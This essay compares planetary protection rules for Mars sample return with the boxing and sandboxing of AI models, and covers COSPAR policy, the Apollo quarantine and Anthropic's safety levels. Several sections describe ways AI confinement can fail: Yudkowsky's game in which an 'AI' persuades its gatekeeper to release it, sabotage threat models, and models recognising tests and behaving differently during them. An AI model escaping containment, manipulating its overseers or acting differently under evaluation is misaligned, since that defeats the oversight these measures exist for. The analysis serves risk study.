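# Planetary protection, sample-return containment and the physical isolation of AI

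## What planetary protection and AI isolation each try to contain

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth and other worlds from contaminating each other with living things or their chemical traces. It dates from the first years of spaceflight and now shapes every plan to bring pieces of Mars to Earth. AI isolation, also called boxing, limits an AI system's contact with the outside world through physical or software barriers. In both, people put something of uncertain danger behind a barrier so that they can study it. The danger is uncertain because the Martian material may hold no life, and because an AI system's developers have to test it to learn what it can do.

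### The rules for spacecraft

Planetary protection addresses contamination in two directions. Forward contamination occurs when a mission carries Earth organisms to another world. The concern is mostly scientific, because a microbe carried to Mars on a drill bit could multiply there, or an instrument could detect it and scientists could mistake it for Martian life. Backward contamination is the release of extraterrestrial material, possibly containing living organisms, into Earth's environment, which could harm people and ecosystems.

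The legal basis for both concerns is Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which ILA American Branch's *Article IX* (2023) reproduces. The article requires states that have joined the treaty to explore other worlds in a way that avoids "their harmful contamination" and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. It does not define harmful contamination or set a numerical limit.

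The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the planetary protection policy that space agencies follow. COSPAR (2026) describes the current policy as a voluntary standard, not legally binding, to help states comply with the Outer Space Treaty. The policy sorts missions into five categories according to where a spacecraft goes and whether it flies past, lands or comes back.

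| Category | Missions | Examples of targets |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later research | Venus, the Moon, comets |
| III | Flybys and orbiters where that chance is significant | Mars, icy moons such as Europa |
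| IV | Landers and probes where that chance is significant | Mars, icy moons such as Europa |
| V | Any mission that brings material back | Mars (restricted), the Moon (unrestricted) |

On the outward journey, technicians can measure the hazard by counting bacterial spores, the hardy dormant form of some bacteria. They heat samples from the spacecraft to 80°C for 15 minutes, culture whatever survives, and treat the result as the spore count. A Mars lander without life-detection instruments may carry at most 500,000 spores, and its surfaces may average no more than 300 per square metre. For a lander that looks for life, the surface limit drops to 30 spores in total, either across the whole machine or on the parts that handle the samples. An orbiter can meet its obligation by staying aloft, with a chance of hitting Mars of no more than 1% in the first 20 years after launch and 5% in the next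 30. These duties end after a period that COSPAR sets at 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds, long enough for a first biological survey.

The return journey has no such count, because nobody has ever seen a Martian organism. A mission that brings material home takes Category V on top of its outbound category. If scientific consensus holds that the target has no native life, the return is unrestricted and only the outbound rules apply. Otherwise the mission is a restricted Earth return, the class whose samples must stay contained until they are sterilised or shown to be safe. COSPAR's guidelines for this class include:

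- an absolute ban on a destructive impact on return;
- containment of the samples, and of any hardware that touched the target body, unless sterilised;
- a way to break the chain of contact, which means ensuring that nothing exposed to Mars reaches Earth uncontained and unsterilised;
- tests for life and biological hazard, or a proven sterilisation process, before any portion of the sample goes out to other laboratories.

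The Moon counts as part of Earth for this purpose, so that travel between the two can remain unrestricted. If the container seems to have failed on the way home and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft must not return. Space agencies commonly limit the chance of releasing an unsterilised particle to one in a million.

Keeping the outbound spacecraft clean also matters for sample return. An Earth microbe that travelled to Mars and back in a sample tube could cause a false positive in a life-detection test. COSPAR warns that this could keep the sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission.

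### From the Martian surface to a laboratory

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, drills cores of rock and seals each one in one of the 43 cigar-sized tubes it took to Mars. According to Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home*, the rover had filled 33 tubes by July 2025 and had left ten on the ground in case it broke down. Under the plan that NASA developed with the European Space Agency (ESA), a lander would touch down, the rover would hand over its tubes, and a small rocket would lift them into orbit around Mars. Nobody has yet attempted a launch from Mars. An ESA orbiter would then catch the container and carry it towards Earth. Because the container's outside may carry Martian dust, it has to travel inside a second vessel that has never touched Mars, which breaks the chain of contact between the two planets.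 A capsule would bring the package down through the atmosphere, and a recovery team would take it to a receiving laboratory, where staff would open it under containment and begin testing for life and hazards.

That plan no longer has a budget. Its estimated cost had risen to $11 billion, with samples arriving as late as 2040, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel it. Congress largely agreed. According to the lawmakers' report, quoted in Payload's *House minibus bill would kill Mars Sample Return*, the spending agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program". The House passed the bill 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The same bill rejected most of the administration's other cuts to NASA.

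NASA has since reopened the question of how to return Perseverance's samples from Mars. Smith (2026) reported in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* on 12 November that Congress did provide $110 million for future Mars missions, without naming sample return, and that an internal team will spend 2027 looking for an affordable way to fetch the tubes. The team will also consider whether some constraints on the mission can be dropped. Smith does not list them, so it is unclear whether they include containment, which adds mass and expense. The team's final report is due in the winter of 2027–28, according to David (2026) in *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*. The tubes should last up to half a century, but the rover has only about ten years of power left, according to Scientific American. Without a working rover, another machine would have to collect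 the tubes.

China may well be the first country to bring back samples from Mars and have to contain them. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch around 2028 on two rockets and return roughly 500 grams of material around 2031. By September 2026 its engineers were developing prototypes and its scientists expected to choose a landing site by the end of the year, according to the mission's chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, in Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026). The samples will go to a new laboratory in Hefei, in eastern China, which will sterilise, unseal and process them and assess their biological risk, according to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026). An official of the organisation that will help run the laboratory confirmed that China will follow COSPAR's policy. Hou calls it the world's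 first planetary protection laboratory, but that leaves out the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, which NASA built for the Apollo missions.

### What it means to isolate an AI system

A current AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. The file does nothing on its own. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto processors and enters text, and the machine computes a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this on their own hardware and under their own rules, and copying the file leaves the original in place.

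A model's reply is only text, but developers often connect the model to another program that carries out commands in the reply and returns the results. The model can then use each result to write the next command. Developers call a model in this arrangement an agent. It can edit files, run programs or browse the internet for hours without a person approving each step.

An agent is usually confined to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. This is often a simulated computer with its own files and with network access that the operator has filtered or switched off. A sandbox can fail because it is itself software and may have flaws or be carelessly configured. An air gap is a stricter measure in which the computer has no network connection to other systems. This prevents attacks over the network, but someone still has to carry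 data in and results out.

The person who reads a model's output is also part of the system. People copy the model's code into other machines and make decisions based on its advice. An information channel is any route by which a model's output can influence people or machines outside the container, including a screen that someone reads.

Developers isolate models during testing because they want to know what a new model can do before they release it to the public, and some abilities are dangerous to test in the open. To measure whether a model can break into computers, for example, testers have to give it tools and a target and let it try. They want the attack to reach only a dummy machine in the sandbox. They also may not know how a new model will behave when a task proves difficult, and a sandbox limits the damage if the model does something nobody requested.

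Protecting the weights from theft is a related task, but the danger comes from outside. The laboratory in Hefei has a loosely similar task, since it must keep Martian samples free of contamination from Earth as well as contain them. The results of failure differ, however, because Earth microbes spoil a Martian sample, whereas a thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's model intact and creates a second one that the developer cannot control.

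### Where the idea of boxing came from

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem that underlies AI isolation. His "confinement problem" was how to run a program on someone's private data without letting the program leak the data to anyone else. Lampson was thinking of ordinary software, but later writers asked what would happen if the confined program were more intelligent than the people confining it.

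Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that an AI could be kept confined, and in 2002 he tried to show why with a role-playing game. Yudkowsky played the AI over a text chat, and a volunteer who had declared that they would never release it played the gatekeeper. In each of the first two games, the volunteer let the AI out. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, and two games are weak evidence. But they shifted attention from physical barriers to the human gatekeeper, and discussions of AI isolation have included arguments about persuasion ever since.

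In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a paper on the possibility of runaway growth in machine intelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested first creating such systems inside a simulated world and watching them there. Nobody could observe a perfectly leakproof simulation, because no information would get out, so there would be little point in running it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy responded in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) by treating confinement as a computer security problem. He defined the problem as keeping an AI from exchanging any information with the outside, through open or hidden channels, unless the people in charge have authorised it. Yampolskiy thus accepts Chalmers's point that some channel has to stay open, and concentrates on controlling that channel.

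The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated boxing as one of several safety measures in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished physical containment, which keeps the system from acting on the world except through approved outputs, from informational containment, which restricts what those outputs can carry. He thought methods that only limit what an AI can do were temporary at best and needed support from methods that shape its goals. All four writers were discussing machines that did not exist and so could not be tested. Developers now use sandboxes every day, mostly to find out what the latest model does.

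### Comparing the two

Direct comparisons between planetary protection and AI isolation are rare, but the historian Dagomar Degroot has linked the two fields through how institutions weigh risks. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) studied NASA's quarantine for the Apollo Moon landings, which leaked but was never tested by a lunar microbe. In *Cosmic luck*, a Deccan Herald article about that research, the journalist Sarah Scoles reports Degroot's view that scientific projects tend to play down unlikely catastrophes and concentrate on smaller, likelier problems. Degroot named climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence as fields with the same tendency. The remark was made in passing and does not address whether methods for containing rock samples would work on software.

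The table compares COSPAR's rules for a restricted return with the ordinary practice of AI developers. The largest difference is in the last row. Scientists can do much of their work on a Martian rock while it stays inside the laboratory's barriers, but an AI system is of no use until some of its output leaves containment.

| | Mars sample return | AI isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What is contained | Martian rock, dust and gas, and unsterilised hardware that touched Mars | The weights, and the actions and output of the running model |
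| What counts as escape | Unsterilised Martian material reaching the environment of Earth or the Moon | A copy of the weights leaving the developer's control, a command taking effect outside the sandbox, or output having an influence outside that nobody approved |
| Why anyone opens the container | To send portions of the sample to other laboratories for study | To learn what the model can do and to use its work |

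## Deciding to treat an unknown thing as dangerous

### The Moon conference of 1964

The assumption that material from another world is dangerous until shown otherwise dates from planning for the Apollo landings. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring home organisms that could destroy life on Earth, as Carter recounts in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001). NASA's planners took little notice of such warnings at first.

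On 29 July 1964 the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences brought together officials from NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture and the Fish and Wildlife Service. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the Apollo missions, they concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that a failure to find it would not prove its absence. They recommended isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind "absolute biological barriers". One reader at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston pencilled "Like witches" in the margin. The officials' reasoning is sound, but it gives no obvious point at which to stop taking precautions, because nobody can search all of the Moon.

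The disagreement became open in September 1965, when staff from the Houston centre met the Public Health Service. Houston's Elbert King argued that the lunar surface was as sterile as anyone could design, because it was airless, dry, bombarded by ultraviolet light and solar particles, and subject to extreme heat and cold. He wanted strict isolation only for material from below the surface. James Goddard, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that no microbe survived anywhere on the Moon, perhaps in some sheltered spot, and nobody could. Goddard insisted on a strict quarantine even if it cost $50 million, and the health officials said the astronauts would not be allowed into the United States without special handling.

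King had good reasons to think life was unlikely, but answering Goddard's question required proof that it was absent, which nobody could supply before a landing. Planetary protection has kept the burden of proof on those who claim life is absent ever since.

### Unknown unknowns and the highest risk group

In 2011 ESA asked the European Science Foundation (ESF), an association of research funders and academies, how sure a Mars mission should be that it won't release Martian material. *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), ESF's report by twelve experts, begins by sorting hazards by how much people know about them.

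Familiar germs are easy to classify by risk. The World Health Organization sorts them into four groups, from microbes unlikely to cause disease (Group 1) to those that cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment (Group 4). The experts used mobile phones as their example of a "known unknown". Scientists could not say whether heavy use raised the risk of glioma, a type of brain cancer, but they knew what to look for and which studies to run.

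Mars is an "unknown unknown". Nobody knows whether it has life, whether a given sample would contain any, or how a Martian organism would interact with life on Earth. Harm could come through a mechanism nobody has thought of, so nobody can list the studies that would settle the matter. The experts agreed that a release would probably have no significant effect, but they called this a consensus of belief because there are no past releases from which to calculate a frequency.

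The European Science Foundation recommended that Mars samples be handled at first like an unfamiliar pathogen that kills a high proportion of the people it infects. Laboratories assign such a pathogen to Risk Group 4 and keep it under the strictest containment until they know enough to move it down. The comparison is loose, because the pathogen is already known to kill people, whereas no Martian organism has harmed anyone. But in both cases, scientists can relax needless containment later, while they may be unable to recapture an organism that has escaped and begun to multiply.

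Timing was another reason for caution. Synthetic biologists learn from each engineered organism before they attempt a more complex one. A Mars sample would land "overnight", in the ESF's word, before scientists had much chance to learn about Martian biology.

### Four versions of the precautionary principle

This default is an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before science has settled how likely it is. In 2005 a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science set five conditions for invoking it:

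- there is considerable scientific uncertainty;
- the scenarios of harm are scientifically reasonable;
- nobody can reduce the uncertainty soon without abstractions and idealisations that create ignorance about something else;
- the harm could be serious, irreversible or otherwise morally unacceptable;
- effective action would be much harder or more expensive later.

The ESF's experts thought that Mars samples fitted these conditions perfectly. The conditions establish when to be cautious, but not how cautious to be. To decide that, the experts turned to four versions of the precautionary principle that the legal scholar Richard Stewart had distinguished in 2002.

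| Version | What it requires | The ESF's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty alone must not prevent regulation | Rejected, because harm is possible and the public would not accept a mission without controls |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm | Rejected, because there are no observations from which to set a level |
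| Best available technology | Use the best technology available to minimise the risk, unless the activity's backers show that there is no appreciable risk | Adopted |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless its backers show that there is no appreciable risk | Rejected, because nobody can show this and the mission would have to be cancelled |

The rejection of a ban is the weakest of the three. It counts cancelling the mission as a drawback, which is true only if the mission is worth its risk, and ESA had asked the experts only how to contain the samples, not whether to fetch them.

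"Best available technology" comes from pollution law. Radiation regulators usually keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" instead, which works because they know roughly what a given dose does to a person. Nobody knows this about Martian dust. Best available technology limits what leaves the source, whatever effect the material might have. Because "available" depends partly on cost, the rule could excuse weak containment on a tight budget. The experts therefore added a fixed limit on the chance of a release, and said that engineers would have to develop new technology if existing methods could not meet it.

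### The meteorite objection

Many scientists consider these precautions excessive because rocks from Mars already fall to Earth. Researchers have identified at least 175 Martian meteorites, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023). If the rocks carry life, Earth has been exposed to it throughout its history without any known disaster. David Paige, a physicist who works on the Perseverance rover, told the magazine that for this reason he does not lie awake worrying about the samples. A second objection is that infectiousness is "a highly evolved trait", as the biosafety expert Rocco Casagrande put it. Germs infect us because their ancestors adapted to hosts like us, and Martian microbes would have had no hosts on Earth to adapt to.

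The National Research Council, which advises the US government, accepted most of the evolutionary argument. Its report *Mars Sample Return* (1997) called the chance that Martian microbes had evolved the ability to invade a host "vanishingly small". The council also doubted that such microbes could spread in the wild, where they would compete with organisms that already use every habitat to its limits. Microbes bred to consume particular substances usually fail outside the laboratory for this reason. The council nevertheless recommended treating samples "as though potentially hazardous until proven otherwise", because the uncertainties were large and the consequences potentially serious. The European Science Foundation was more cautious about viruses. The council had thought an extraterrestrial source of them extremely unlikely, but the foundation's experts wanted containment to allow for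 virus-like particles because nobody could show that the risk was zero.

In 2009 the National Research Council responded to the argument that Martian meteorites have reached Earth without apparent harm. Nobody knows whether a microbe could survive the blast that throws a rock off Mars, the radiation on the journey and the impact on Earth. If the trip sterilises meteorites, their apparent harmlessness doesn't show that a sealed core carried home gently by a spacecraft would be safe. Present evidence also cannot establish whether Martian life has harmed Earth in the past.

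Michael Daly and colleagues exposed microbes to radiation under the cold, dry conditions of a trip through space, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium known for resisting radiation, repaired its DNA five times better when cold and dry than when it faced the radiation alone. The team estimated that buried microbes could survive hundreds of millions of years of background radiation on Mars. This bears on both sides of the dispute, because it makes it more plausible that a sample would contain a living organism and that meteorites have already delivered some to Earth.

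Both sides agree that the probability of harm is low, but they disagree about whether that is enough when the harm could extend to the whole biosphere. The council's 2009 committee acknowledged that high containment was "a deliberate decision to adopt a conservative approach" and did not reflect what the committee expected Martian organisms to be like.

### Changing the class when evidence arrives

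Any Martian life would probably resemble extremophiles, the organisms that live in Earth's harshest places, and earlier assessments had assumed that these do not cause disease in humans. An updated ESF review, which Stoll (2026) presented in *2025 ESF MSR study* on 15 January, recommended weakening that assumption because extremophiles could endanger people with weak immune systems, even if they are generally not very virulent.

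The same review found that Perseverance is very unlikely to have collected anything alive, because it cannot drill deep enough to reach material sheltered from cosmic radiation. The review rated these samples as less risky than material from deeper underground, but still recommended no reduction in precautions. It also advised an immediate re-evaluation if anyone confirms a sign of life on Mars before the samples come back. One of the rover's cores may hold evidence of ancient life, but nobody has confirmed it.

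The Moon is an example of how a danger classification can be lowered. Early in 1970, a committee of US government agencies reviewed the results of the first two landings and concluded that quarantine was unnecessary, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Its main reason was the conditions on the Moon, which had probably lasted billions of years. King had made much the same argument in 1965, but by 1970 scientists had samples from two sites, and the Apollo 11 crew had spent 21 days in isolation without a sign of illness. NASA still quarantined the Apollo 14 crew in 1971 before ending the practice.

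Mars may not follow the same course. The National Research Council warned in 1997 that a sterile first sample would create pressure to relax the rules at the same time as later missions began to target places where life was more likely. It therefore wanted an independent scientific review before anyone relaxed them.

### Does AI meet the conditions for precaution?

The ESF did not consider AI, but UNESCO's conditions are general enough to apply to it. The most capable AI models clearly meet the condition of scientific uncertainty. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show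 that the risk is high.

The scenarios in which AI causes harm are at least as reasonable as those for Mars. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Version 3.4, 2026) covers models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The weapons scenario extends abilities that testers have already measured, whereas nobody has measured anything about a Martian organism. The sabotage scenario requires more assumptions, since a model would need both the ability to sabotage and some tendency to do it.

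It is less clear that AI meets the condition about reducing uncertainty. A developer can test a model as soon as it exists, but quick tests are idealised, since answering questions about virology is much easier than growing a virus. Anthropic supported a more realistic study, an extensive laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous and noted that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The condition therefore fits the newest models better than older ones with a long record of use.

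How severe the harm from an AI could be depends on the model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and a program that sorts email could not cause one. It would therefore make little sense to put all AI in a single class, as COSPAR can do with samples from Mars.

Whether delay makes action harder depends largely on who has a model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, it cannot recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access can add restrictions later or withdraw the model, though it cannot undo harm already done.

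Anthropic's policy has resembled two of Stewart's versions at different times. It began with something like a margin of safety. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective computing power to reach a dangerous ability. In 2024 the company dropped the fixed figure because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The ESF had rejected a margin of safety because it similarly lacked evidence.

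Anthropic's policy is now closer to a standard of best available technology and has no equivalent of the ESF's fixed limit. It separates the measures Anthropic expects to achieve alone from those it thinks the whole industry would need, and Anthropic does not commit to the second set on its own. If existing containment is inadequate, the ESF's rule requires engineers to invent something better before the samples return, whereas Anthropic's policy allows development to continue in some circumstances even if the industry-wide standard can't be met.

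In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the prohibitory version, calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants development to slow down (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November 2026 he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing release is more like keeping a sample in the laboratory than cancelling the mission.

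### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels when it published the first version of its policy in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic.

Biologists classify organisms by risk group and the laboratories that handle them by biosafety level. Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it limited the term to safeguards and introduced "capability thresholds" for models, which brought the scheme closer to the biological one. The same revision moved the burden of proof in Goddard's direction. Staff had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but now had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it has applied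 the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The borrowing is limited because AI developers have no agreed top level to use as a default. Biosafety level 4 is an established standard with working laboratories, so the ESF could assign an unknown organism to it. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more, but has since abandoned that plan. In version 3.4 of its policy, ASLs describe only the safeguards on existing models. For more capable models, the policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control rather than a list of controls, which Anthropic found "overly rigid".

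A laboratory at biosafety level 4 keeps the organism inside, while ASL-3 allows the public to use the model. ASL-3 consists largely of filters that block dangerous requests and replies, and security against theft of the weights.

Anthropic has also lowered a class. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had originally set, did not call for ASL-3. The Moon's class was lowered after two landings and a review by several agencies, whereas Anthropic revised its own view of the threat.

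### What developers know in advance

If Martian microbes exist, their nature is already fixed, whereas an AI model is the product of its developers' choices. Amodei argues that the model's risk therefore depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the odds are not set in advance. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but the difference is real. In the ESF's terms, AI development resembles synthetic biology, because each model builds on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with previous models as part of its case that new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. Such experience is a good reason not to put every new model in the highest class.

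Developers who study a model in advance still need isolation, because most of that study consists of running the model. Their findings may also be least reliable for the strongest models. The Anthropic report acknowledges that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

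In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a small-scale precautionary default, though it requires a report rather than stronger containment.

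### When a class goes out of date

A Martian rock in a sealed tube changes very little, so a finding about it should remain valid, but an AI system can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, and many now work as agents. A model that was harmless when it could only answer questions may be dangerous with a network connection and a password. It therefore makes more sense to classify the model together with its tools and permissions than the weights alone.

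Anthropic's policy has partly allowed for this. From October 2024 it required a comprehensive reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements since training. The current version requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days if the company decides a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

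The National Research Council's warning about later Mars missions also applies to AI models. A good record for one model does not show that its successor is safe, just as a sterile sample from one crater does not show that the next site is lifeless. Space agencies will have years between missions to reconsider, while AI developers may have only months between models.

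## Setting a limit on the probability of release

Once people treat something as dangerous, they have to decide how reliable its container must be. No barrier is perfect, and each improvement adds cost and mass. Planetary protection has used numerical limits for this purpose since the early 1960s, first for microbes that spacecraft might carry to other planets and later for samples brought back to Earth.

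### The Sagan–Coleman calculation

In October 1959 NASA ordered the sterilisation of any payload that might hit another world. Taken strictly, this meant killing or removing every microbe on board, which even hospitals do not achieve. The harshest treatments would also have damaged the equipment. According to Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), a NASA history, L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated in 1962 that the best methods could cut the chance of a lander carrying a living microbe to one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. A NASA conference adopted this figure as its goal, which was therefore based on what engineers could achieve rather than on how much contamination would harm Mars.

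Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman started from a scientific aim instead. They wanted researchers to be able to carry out many biological experiments on Mars before contamination became likely, and they set the desired chance of success at 99.9%, as Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) explained in *Contamination of Mars*. That left a 10⁻³ chance of contamination for all missions to share. For a single mission, the calculation comes down to a simple approximation:

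probability of contamination ≈ m × P

Here m is the average number of living microbes that the spacecraft releases, and P is the chance that a given microbe survives, multiplies and contaminates a significant part of the planet. Engineers can work backwards from a limit to find how clean a mission must be. In a similar calculation for Venus, Jaffe put the chance of a microbe finding suitable conditions at 10⁻³, so a 10⁻⁴ limit on contamination allowed a one-in-ten chance of releasing living organisms into the upper atmosphere.

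Later versions broke the calculation into more steps. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) describes one that an earlier committee applied in 2000 to Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. It starts with the number of living microbes on the spacecraft before launch and multiplies it by factors for:

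- microbes that do not grow in laboratory cultures, and so escape the count;
- survival of cleaning before launch;
- survival of the cruise through space;
- survival of the radiation near Europa;
- the chance of landing where surface material can reach the ocean;
- burial in the ice;
- survival and growth at the destination.

The 2000 committee ran the calculation for four classes of microbe with different resistance to radiation. The combined result was 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, below the limit of 10⁻⁴.

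### Sharing out a contamination budget

In May 1964 a COSPAR study group met in Florence to agree on values for the calculation. Each member gave a best estimate for every factor, and the group converged on 10⁻⁴, according to Sagan and colleagues. COSPAR then recommended keeping the chance that a lander carried even one living organism below 10⁻⁴. It also recommended a chance of no more than 3 × 10⁻⁵ that an unsterilised spacecraft flying past or orbiting a planet would accidentally hit it.

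Two years later a COSPAR subcommittee recommended that all missions together have no more than a 10⁻³ chance of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration. According to Meltzer, COSPAR allotted 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ each to the United States and the Soviet Union and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to all other countries combined.

NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions by type and by how many similar missions NASA expected to fly. The officer first allotted 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ to each of the two Viking missions to Mars. After earlier Mariner missions went well, the officer raised the Viking missions' combined allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly half the American total. This system's strength was that it treated small risks as cumulative, so a country that wanted to fly more missions had to make each one cleaner.

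### Why committees stopped multiplying

The calculation depended on numbers that nobody knew well. Estimates of the microbes in a Viking-type landing capsule ran from 100,000 to 1 billion, which changed the sterilisation time needed by more than 20 hours, according to Meltzer. In 1967 Sagan and colleagues thought that the probabilities in dispute were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. They nevertheless opposed relaxing the limits, arguing that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to, and they refused to treat a 1% risk as zero when so much was at stake. In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell instead concluded that the requirements might be too strict, after counting the science lost when missions fail to collect data as well as the science lost to contamination.

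The formula also treats each microbe's fate as independent of the others'. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that the microbes' fates are linked because they all land on the same planet. Suppose there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that Mars suits every microbe from Earth, and that otherwise it kills them all. If a spacecraft releases 1,000 microbes, the formula gives a contamination probability of about 10%. The correct probability is 10⁻⁴, because either all the microbes survive or none do.

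Harrison and North compared this to tossing a thumbtack. Someone who has never watched the tack fall may reasonably think heads and tails are equally likely. But the chance of ten heads in a row depends on how the tosses are related. It is about 0.1% if they are independent, 50% if the tack always lands the same way, and about 9% for someone who thinks every degree of bias is equally plausible.

The National Research Council rejected multiplying the factors together in 2012 because its committee thought that nearly all of them could be wrong by orders of magnitude and that several overlapped. Surviving the cruise and surviving the radiation near Europa both depend on a microbe's resistance to radiation, so multiplying the two partly counts the same deaths twice. In the 2000 calculation, these two alone cut the number of microbes by a factor of between a million and 100 billion.

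Analysts could also lower the estimate by adding factors. According to the National Research Council, NASA's Juno mission to Jupiter met the 10⁻⁴ standard only after its analysis included the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. That factor was relevant, but multiplying by another probability can only lower the result, so a team under pressure has a reason to keep looking for more.

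The committee instead recommended seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination lacks liquid water or an accessible source of chemical energy. A single yes exempts the mission from the strictest measures. If every answer is no, engineers must heat the whole spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours. This avoids compounding errors but still involves numbers, since one question is whether the chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 10⁻⁴.

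COSPAR dropped most of its numerical approach in 1982 but formally adopted a limit of 10⁻⁴ for icy bodies in 2011. A National Research Council committee could find no recorded rationale for the figure and could not devise one. Sagan and colleagues had described how the Florence group reached it, but their account does not explain why the resulting risk was acceptable. The committee kept the figure because it was conservative, achievable and familiar. If one mission flew each decade for 1,000 years, each with a risk of 10⁻⁴, the total risk would be about 1%.

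### The limit for samples from Mars

The limit for material coming back is stricter and applies to a different event. The current European standard, which Stoll quotes, dates from 2019. It allows at most a 10⁻⁶ chance that a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or more in diameter enters Earth's environment in the first 100 years after launch from Mars. "Particle" includes pieces of flight hardware exposed to Martian material.

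The European Science Foundation had recommended the same probability and size in 2012, but without the 100-year period. The period matters because the landing lasts minutes, while the samples could spend decades in a laboratory. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the limit would allow a one-in-100-million chance of release each year.

The experts call the required probability of no release, here 99.9999%, the level of assurance. They defined it in terms of particles because engineers can design for a particle size and verify the design remotely. A gas-tight seal would be much harder to build and monitor, and sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor. If a sensor indicated a leak as the capsule approached Earth, controllers would have little time to work out whether the seal or the sensor had failed.

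NASA's planetary protection officer, John Rummel, proposed the first version of the limit in 1999, with a particle size of 0.2 micrometres. Laboratories treated liquids and air passed through filters of that size as sterile, and a workshop the same year put the smallest plausible free-living cell at about 0.25 micrometres. Microbiologists then found smaller cells. *Pelagibacter ubique*, a common ocean bacterium, can be as little as 0.12 micrometres across, and some bacteria from 120,000-year-old Greenland ice passed through a 0.1-micrometre filter.

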